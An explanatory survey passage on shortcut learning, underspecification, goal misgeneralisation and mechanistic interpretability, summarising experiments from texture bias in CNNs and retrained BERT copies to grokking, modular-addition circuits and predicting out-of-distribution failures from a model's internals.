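In the late 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole image, recognise objects by shape or by texture. CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which have little texture. Reliance on texture could explain this, but so could the unfamiliar format, since their training data contained no drawings.

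Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so either cue alone was enough for them to classify an image.

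When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks did so 17.2 to 42.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The same kind of network could therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary photographs had not required it to. Networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape, had the right label among their top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs. When trained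 and tested on the repainted pictures, such networks did so for 10 per cent.

The network trained on repainted pictures was also more robust to noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion in the study except blurring, although it had never trained on any of them.

Texture is less clearly a shortcut than location was for the stars and moons. Elephant skin is evidence of an elephant, and the researchers told the human participants that there was no right answer. The experiment shows that people and networks used different strategies, but calling the networks' strategy a shortcut assumes that we wanted the networks to classify as people do.

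### One hundred copies of BERT

ImageNet networks differed in how strongly they relied on texture, but they also differed in design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much a model's strategy can vary when the design and the data stay the same. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same weights, except in the small classifier that produced the final answer, and saw the same examples in different orders.

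On an ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, each pair of copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions.

The researchers then used HANS, which tests for three shortcuts that such training data might encourage. A model using any of these shortcuts concludes from the words two sentences share that the first implies the second. This conclusion is right for some pairs in HANS and wrong for others, and guessing would score 50 per cent on both kinds.

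| Shortcut: assume that a sentence implies | Example where this is wrong | Scores where the shortcut is right | Scores where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 93–98% | 5–55% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| Any complete phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 96–100% | 3–24% |

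Scores varied most in the first row. Some of its questions swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these, the copies scored from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Copies that scored 0 did much worse than guessing, so they must have been following a rule. Even the best copies were far from reliable, so they can't be described as having learned grammar while the others learned a shortcut.

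*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same copies. The copies that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good weight settings separated by worse ones. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation that training can end at many equally good weight settings and small accidents determine which one it reaches.

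Nobody had designed the training data to be ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found similar spreads in scores with artificial data. In one experiment, 50 copies of a network trained to replace symbols all scored above 99 per cent on the ordinary test, but their scores on an altered test ranged from almost 0 to over 90 per cent.

### Retraining as a test for underspecification

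D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. They distinguished underspecification, in which the training data leave the choice of rule open, from structural failure, in which the data favour the wrong rule. Colored MNIST is an example of structural failure, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. All copies of a model should have the same defect in a structural failure, whereas underspecified copies may fail in different ways.

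The researchers retrain a model several times while varying something that should not matter, such as the seed for the random number generator. They confirm that the copies score nearly equally on the ordinary test, then give them a stress test on altered data. They look at how widely the copies' stress-test scores spread, whether ordinary test scores predict them, and whether the copies differ systematically.

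The 100 copies of BERT show both patterns. Their scores varied widely when subject and object were swapped, but every copy scored between 0 and 4 per cent on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers". This uniform failure may mean that the data favoured the shortcut, but it could also come from a bias that all the copies share, such as simplicity bias.

D'Amour and colleagues use a model of an epidemic to show how data can leave a choice open. If *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious, then the number of infections *I* changes as

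d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*S*/*N*)*I* − *I*/*D*,

where *S* is the number of people still susceptible and *N* is the population. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. The early data reveal only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two early curves are almost identical, but in the first epidemic about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5 per cent.

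The same problem occurs in real medical data. Genetic variants often occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one of a group of variants without losing accuracy. Researchers built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, using different variants from each group. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so picking the model that scored best on the British group would have been little better than picking one at random for use on the others. They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50. The copies scored about 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, with a spread of about 0.11 points, but differed in their robustness to altered images.

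Failures can also be specific to one trained copy of a model. In a mathematical analysis of a simple kind of network, D'Amour and colleagues found small shifts in the input that tripled the error of one copy and hardly affected another. A tester looking for one model's weak points may therefore learn little about its replacement, even one with the same design and training data.

### How well a feature predicts and how easily a network extracts it

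Experimenters need to vary features separately to find out why a network relies on one instead of another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

Their artificial examples contain two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number predicts the label, and predictivity is the probability that this prediction is correct, which they set at 0.9 for the core feature and at 0.9 or less for the shortcut. They spread both numbers over an input of 100 values and scaled up the shortcut's contribution to make it more available.

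Some reliance on the shortcut can be justified, because even a weaker cue may add information. The researchers therefore measured how far each network's reliance exceeded that of the best possible classifier, and called the excess the shortcut bias. When both features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they favoured it even though it predicted the label less well. The bias was larger in networks with more layers.

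Linear models showed relatively little bias, whereas the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on an amplified shortcut. Their model could memorise exceptions to the shortcut from random noise in the input, which the inputs here lack. This difference suggests that amplitude can favour a shortcut in more than one way.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer whose units pass on only positive signals. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of each class's average value from zero, which increases with predictivity. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to values of *μ* of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification were more than about 24 per cent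 greater. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be tiny at that threshold. In the experiments, they amplified the shortcut by as much as 64 times.

In pictures, availability can depend on size. When each picture contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network favoured the larger object even if its colour was the less reliable cue. Similarly, networks trained to identify photographed birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They identified more birds on the "wrong" background when the researchers made the birds larger, cut away parts of the background or removed its colour.

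Availability and predictivity are harder to separate when researchers have not planted the features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the cue's correlation with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### An agent that runs past the coin

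A shortcut can also be a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Going right therefore earned the same reward as going for the coin.

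When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still avoid obstacles but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves gets stuck instead when the level changes. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated the probability that a given path came from an agent pursuing some goal. It was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for the path of an agent that had memorised its moves.

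The agent might have learned to go right or to head for the wall next to the coin, since both rules fitted its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward to expect, had learned a different shortcut from the same training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

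An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the test can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while an agent that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze, an agent that had to find a piece of cheese kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large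 area during training.

### Networks that learn algorithms

The intended rule is easiest to define when it is an algorithm, but even then training examples may not identify it. Breadth-first search and depth-first search, two ways of exploring a network of points, normally give different results. On a tree, which has no loops, they give the same answer, so training examples that contain only trees cannot show which one is intended.

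Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, studied networks that learn classic algorithms from examples of inputs and outputs. The networks were trained on graphs (points joined by lines) with 16 points each, then tested on graphs with 64.

One task was to find the points whose removal would split a graph. All the network designs scored 100 per cent on new graphs of the training size, but between 69 and 88 per cent on the larger ones. A related task was to find "bridges", the lines whose removal would split a graph. Accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30 per cent to above 90 per cent after accuracy on small graphs was already almost perfect. Stopping training when accuracy on small graphs levelled off could therefore have produced a network that did much worse on larger ones.

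Part of the difficulty came from a cue in the benchmark's numbering of the points. Its designers spread the numbers evenly from 0 to 1, so the gap between neighbouring numbers depended on the size of the graph. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16 points failed on a 16-point piece of a larger graph, where the numbers ran only from 0 to 0.25. When Mahdavi and colleagues sometimes used random numbers in the right order during training, the average score on tasks that depend on the numbering rose from 60 to 66 per cent.

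Even a high score on larger graphs did not show that a network had learned the algorithm. One of their networks scored 98 per cent on bridges, but nearly all the bridges in that test were in chains that dangled from the main body of the graph. The researchers therefore built a stricter out-of-distribution test from 1,000 pairs of graphs, using the same definition of a bridge. In one graph of each pair, a single line joined two clusters and was therefore a bridge. In the other, a second line also joined the clusters, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network classified the first line correctly in both graphs for 7 of the 1,000 pairs. Guessing would have succeeded for about 250.

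### Six shortcuts hidden in reasoning traces

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. This chain of thought gives them more information to use, but it can also contain accidental cues. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chain of thought, where the model has access to all its earlier steps, with recursive models, which start a fresh text for each part of the problem and pass only the result back. A recursive model therefore has access only to the part it is working on.

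The chain-of-thought model and the recursive model were small networks of the same design, trained on the same nested calculations, such as "add the square of 2 to the double of 4", in which only the last digit of each result counts. Both were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. On problems that needed 25 to 50 per cent more written steps than the longest in training, the chain-of-thought model scored 24.5 per cent and the recursive model 99.3 per cent. On still longer problems, the chain-of-thought model fell to about 10 per cent, the score expected from guessing a digit. These results show that the chain-of-thought model failed to extend what it had learned to longer problems, but not which rule it had learned.

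The researchers therefore planted shortcuts in the training data. In one task, the model works out a number *z*, squares it twice, and adds another number *y*. In training, they chose *y* so that the final answer always equalled *z*. If *z* is 3, for example, squaring it twice gives 81, which counts as 1 in this task, so they set *y* to 2 and the answer is 3. A model can get this right by calculating 1 + 2 or by copying the 3 from earlier in its text. In the altered test, *y* might be 5, so the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

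At the final step, the recursive model receives the 1 but not the original 3. It cannot recover the 3 from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

The other five tasks had different cues. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of model, and how often the chain-of-thought model gave the answer the shortcut predicted. Each percentage is based on 300 problems.

| Cue that matched the answer in training | Chain of thought, ordinary test | Chain of thought, altered test | Chain of thought, answers matching the shortcut | Recursive model, altered test |
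|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number used in a hidden step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where the result was 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer stood at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

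In the first five tasks, the answer is a digit, so a model guessing at random would match the shortcut only about one time in ten. The match rates are therefore strong evidence that the chain-of-thought models had learned the planted rules, including some that a person would be unlikely to notice. The last task has a yes-or-no answer, so every wrong answer matches the shortcut. The evidence for that task is the model's score of 9.7 per cent, where guessing would have given 50.

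The recursive models did better because they had no access to the cue, but this does not show that they were less prone to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also tried tasks where the value passed to the final step identified *z* uniquely, so the recursive models could learn the shortcut too. Yang and colleagues left these tasks out of the comparison because the cue was no longer hidden. A network's design can similarly rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned to sort stars and moons by location.

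In these experiments, a single planted cue matched the answer in every training problem, and the researchers knew exactly what to hide. A real collection of reasoning traces probably contains many cues that are right only some of the time and that overlap with one another and with the correct reasoning. Hiding earlier steps is also harder when nobody knows which of them the next step needs. The high match rates show that a model can learn a cue-based rule while scoring almost perfectly on an ordinary test, but they are not an estimate of how often large language models do so.

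## Inspecting a model's internal computation to predict where it fails

Experiments with planted cues infer a model's rule from its answers to altered questions, so they cover only the alterations someone has thought of. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the network's internal computation. They look for a circuit, the set of units and connections that carries out a given computation, and often check it by ablation, disabling part of the network to see what depends on it. If researchers can tell from a circuit which procedure a model uses, they should also be able to predict which altered questions it will get wrong.

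The most complete results come from small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

### From stored answers to a procedure

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations like this one. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its attention heads pass information between positions in the input. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

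A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the missing entries until about step 100,000, and was nearly perfect on them only after close to a million steps. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. Someone who tested the network at step 10,000 would have correctly concluded that it had only memorised its training answers, but could not have predicted the later improvement from its score.

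Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects and the training data covered 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise within the allotted training, even with 95 per cent of the table.

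### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its procedure places the numbers on a circle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

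1. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines them into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and obtains sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) in a similar way.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

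With a single value of *k*, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network therefore added up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

Ablation supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

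Nanda and colleagues then took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how much each one relied on the five frequencies.

| Passes through the training data | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, without help from the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The network came to rely on the five frequencies for its training answers, but test loss stayed high |
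| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers faded from the weights, and test loss suddenly dropped |

The procedure was therefore in place well before the test score improved. The score lagged because the memorised answers were still interfering with the procedure. An inspection just before the jump could have revealed an ability that the test missed, but the researchers knew which frequencies to look for only because they had already analysed the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the change would come.

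The networks were trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that need less weight. A memorised table needs more weight for every entry it holds, while the circular procedure needs the same amount however many entries there are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation of grokking as a competition between the two circuits. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. Weight decay is probably not the only cause of grokking. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

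Knowing the procedure lets us work out which changes to the task the network can handle. It can add new pairs of numbers, since it gives correct answers for pairs left out of its training data. It can't take larger numbers such as 114, because it has no symbols for them. It would also fail if the rule changed to addition modulo 97, because its circles have exactly 113 places. Its solution is principled, but it only covers addition modulo 113.

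### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network's design could produce a different procedure. They called the procedure found by Nanda and colleagues the "clock", because it adds angles the way a clock hand moves round the dial. They found a different procedure, which they called the "pizza", in a similar network that added modulo 59 with fixed instead of learned attention.

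The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

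The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when *a* and *b* are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but all have their midpoint at the centre, so the procedure cannot distinguish their sums.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The pizza network used three main circles, with *k* equal to 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, so the factor is only 0.03. The factor for the same pair is 0.53 on the second circle and 0.34 on the third, so the network can still use those circles to identify the answer.

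Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the pizza network scored 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the formula predicts. With three circles it scored 91.4 per cent, while the clock network scored 100 per cent. The formula's predictions held only after the researchers had removed circles. In the intact network the circles compensate for one another, so someone who looked at a single circle would have predicted many errors that the network does not make.

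### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference between clock and pizza is more superficial than it seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

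In the networks' approximate version, a unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Each group contains many wrong answers, but the groups for different circles overlap only around the right one. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also counted the circles in trained networks, including clocks and pizzas, and found the same growth.

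In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 700 trained networks, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both published networks arranged their inputs in the same pizza-like disc after the attention step, where the two procedures should differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

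The two networks that Zhong and colleagues measured still behaved differently. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between *a* and *b* in the pizza network, and much less in the clock network. Networks can therefore share an abstract algorithm but have different weak spots. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, and predicting where they fail requires a detailed one.

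### Many small rules for arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. To find which components mattered, they ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. The set of components they found, called a circuit, accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it got right. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough.

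Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. None of them could produce 158 alone, but each adds a little to its score, and together they raise it above the scores of the alternatives. The researchers classed 91 per cent of the important units as heuristics of this kind and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

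Disabling all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which that type's rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The remaining heuristics kept it from falling further. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. Together, the heuristic units raised the score of the right answer less on the problems it got wrong, even though slightly more of them applied to those problems. Some units stayed inactive on problems that fitted their pattern, and others raised the score only slightly. The difference in their combined effect was small, so it would be a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular problem right.

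Unlike the memorisation that precedes grokking, the bag of heuristics persisted as training continued. The developers of Pythia-6.9B released copies of the model from throughout its training. The earliest copy that did arithmetic well already relied on the same kind of mechanism, and no other procedure replaced it later. The models in the study read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes column addition difficult. The researchers note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

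Two partial rules can also combine into a nearly exact method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. The last-digit rule from the multiple-choice addition test is a shortcut by itself, but it determines the answer when combined with a size estimate that is off by less than 5. If the estimate is too far off, the model's errors should be multiples of ten. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation would have been a poor basis for predicting its errors.

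### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

A bag of heuristics gives a clearer forecast when there are only a few rules and we know when they conflict. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" For quantities with numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, the answer depends on the sign of

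(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

Here the first bracket is about 1.96, because 110 is much larger than 1.2. The second is −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger than 110 cm.

The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. This alone does not reveal the strategy, because a model that converted both quantities to metres imprecisely would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. One formula used only the true total. Another used two cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger.

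When Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, compared metric lengths, the two cues (the number difference and the unit difference) explained 82 per cent of the variation in its preferences across all questions, and the true total explained 69 per cent. On the close calls, the two cues explained 76 per cent and the true total 2 per cent. Imprecise unit conversion would not produce this pattern. Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly. Changing the parts that represented the two cues shifted its answers more effectively than changing the parts that corresponded to rival explanations.

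If this account is right, the model should do well on most comparisons, including ones with new values, but make systematic errors when the number and the unit favour opposite answers and their effects nearly cancel out. A test with quantities picked at random from a wide range would include few such questions.

### Memory and procedure in the same network

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that language models stored memorised exceptions by slightly adjusting their general procedure, without building a separate table. The cleanup phase of grokking, by contrast, suggests that memorised answers and a general procedure are separate parts, one of which can be removed. The models were trained on tasks such as four-digit addition with some wrong answers mixed in, which they memorised. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, it still computed the intermediate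 results of the correct calculation, and disrupting that calculation also damaged its memory of the exception. Finding a circuit for correct addition therefore doesn't prove that the model will add correctly on a given input.

Training data offer another way to tell stored answers from procedures. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents influenced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. Different factual questions depended on different documents, whereas the same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical problems of one type. These documents often showed how to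 solve such problems with a formula or code.

This suggests that the models had learned something reusable about the mathematics, so they should handle new values better in mathematical problems than in factual questions. But what they learned may not be correct for the whole class of problems, because a model could also learn a bag of heuristics from documents that demonstrate a method. The researchers could examine only a sample of the training data, so an answer missing from that sample may have appeared elsewhere.

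### Forecasting from attention in 270 models

A stricter test of an interpretation is to predict how models will behave on altered data using only how they process ordinary data, then check the predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* to 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

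| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | Training and ordinary test | Valid | Valid |
| (())) | Training and ordinary test | Invalid | Invalid |
|)( | Altered test only | Valid | Invalid |

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All scored at least 99 per cent on the ordinary test. On the altered strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18 accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. This rule would wrongly accept half of the invalid strings in the ordinary test, so these models must have been using something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

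To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention at the end of ordinary strings. In some heads, attention strength distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. If a head did this for at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings, they predicted that the model would use nesting.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head leaned towards nesting on the altered strings. About a third of the nesting models had no such head, so this sign missed them. Li and colleagues also compared several predictors on held-out models. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

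| Information used | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track the nesting condition | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Anyone who had already trained similar models could therefore predict failures better without inspecting the model's internal computation. Inspection was more useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, because the settings alone were then almost useless for prediction.

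When Li and colleagues ablated attention by making all heads spread it evenly, models with one type of tracking head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if the head helped to apply the rule. Surprisingly, models with another type became better at it. Both types were signs of the nesting rule, but the second hindered its use. The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and this effect was only weakly related to the effect on altered strings. Ablations on ordinary data alone would therefore have revealed little about what the models needed for the altered test.

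Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the result in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but a shortcut that always moves the first auxiliary verb would pick "doesn't". Attention heads that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which models would get this right, with a score of 0.76, but disabling those heads had almost no effect.

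Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism, much as a symptom can help to diagnose a disease that it does not cause. Causal evidence can still be useful. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which features with a causal role on ordinary data predicted errors on altered data better than features without one. In the bracket task, the researchers also knew both candidate rules and could look for signs of one of them. They would not have thought to look for the first-bracket rule, which appeared only on the altered strings.

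### Comparing circuits across kinds of picture

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, proposed a measure that does not require a list of candidate rules. It rests on the idea that a robust image classifier should recognise a dog in the same way in a photograph and in a painting. For each class of object and each kind of picture, called a domain, they extract the circuit that the network uses. They then measure how similar the circuits are as graphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one domain and class *j* in another, and there are *c* classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

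(1/*c*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *S*<sub>ii</sub> − (1/(*c*(*c* − 1))) Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *S*<sub>ij</sub>.

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.9 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the two comparisons between dog and horse give 0.2 and 0.4. The score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It falls if the network handles dogs differently in paintings than in photographs, or if its dog and horse circuits become more alike.

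The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Banerjee and colleagues compared 48 models that combined four network designs, four training methods (three meant to improve generalisation across domains) and three forms of regularisation. They trained each model on three of the four image styles and used the fourth as the OOD test. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and OOD accuracy on PACS and two larger collections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictor ranked the models in exactly the order of their OOD accuracy.

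| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Best measure based on similarity of activations | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The alternatives that the paper emphasises are the activation measures, which compare the patterns of activity that pictures produce in the network. Ordinary accuracy on the training domains is a tougher comparison because it takes almost no extra work to measure. In a model-selection trial, the best model was among the top five by circuit alignment and among the top seven by ordinary accuracy, a modest gain for the effort of extracting circuits.

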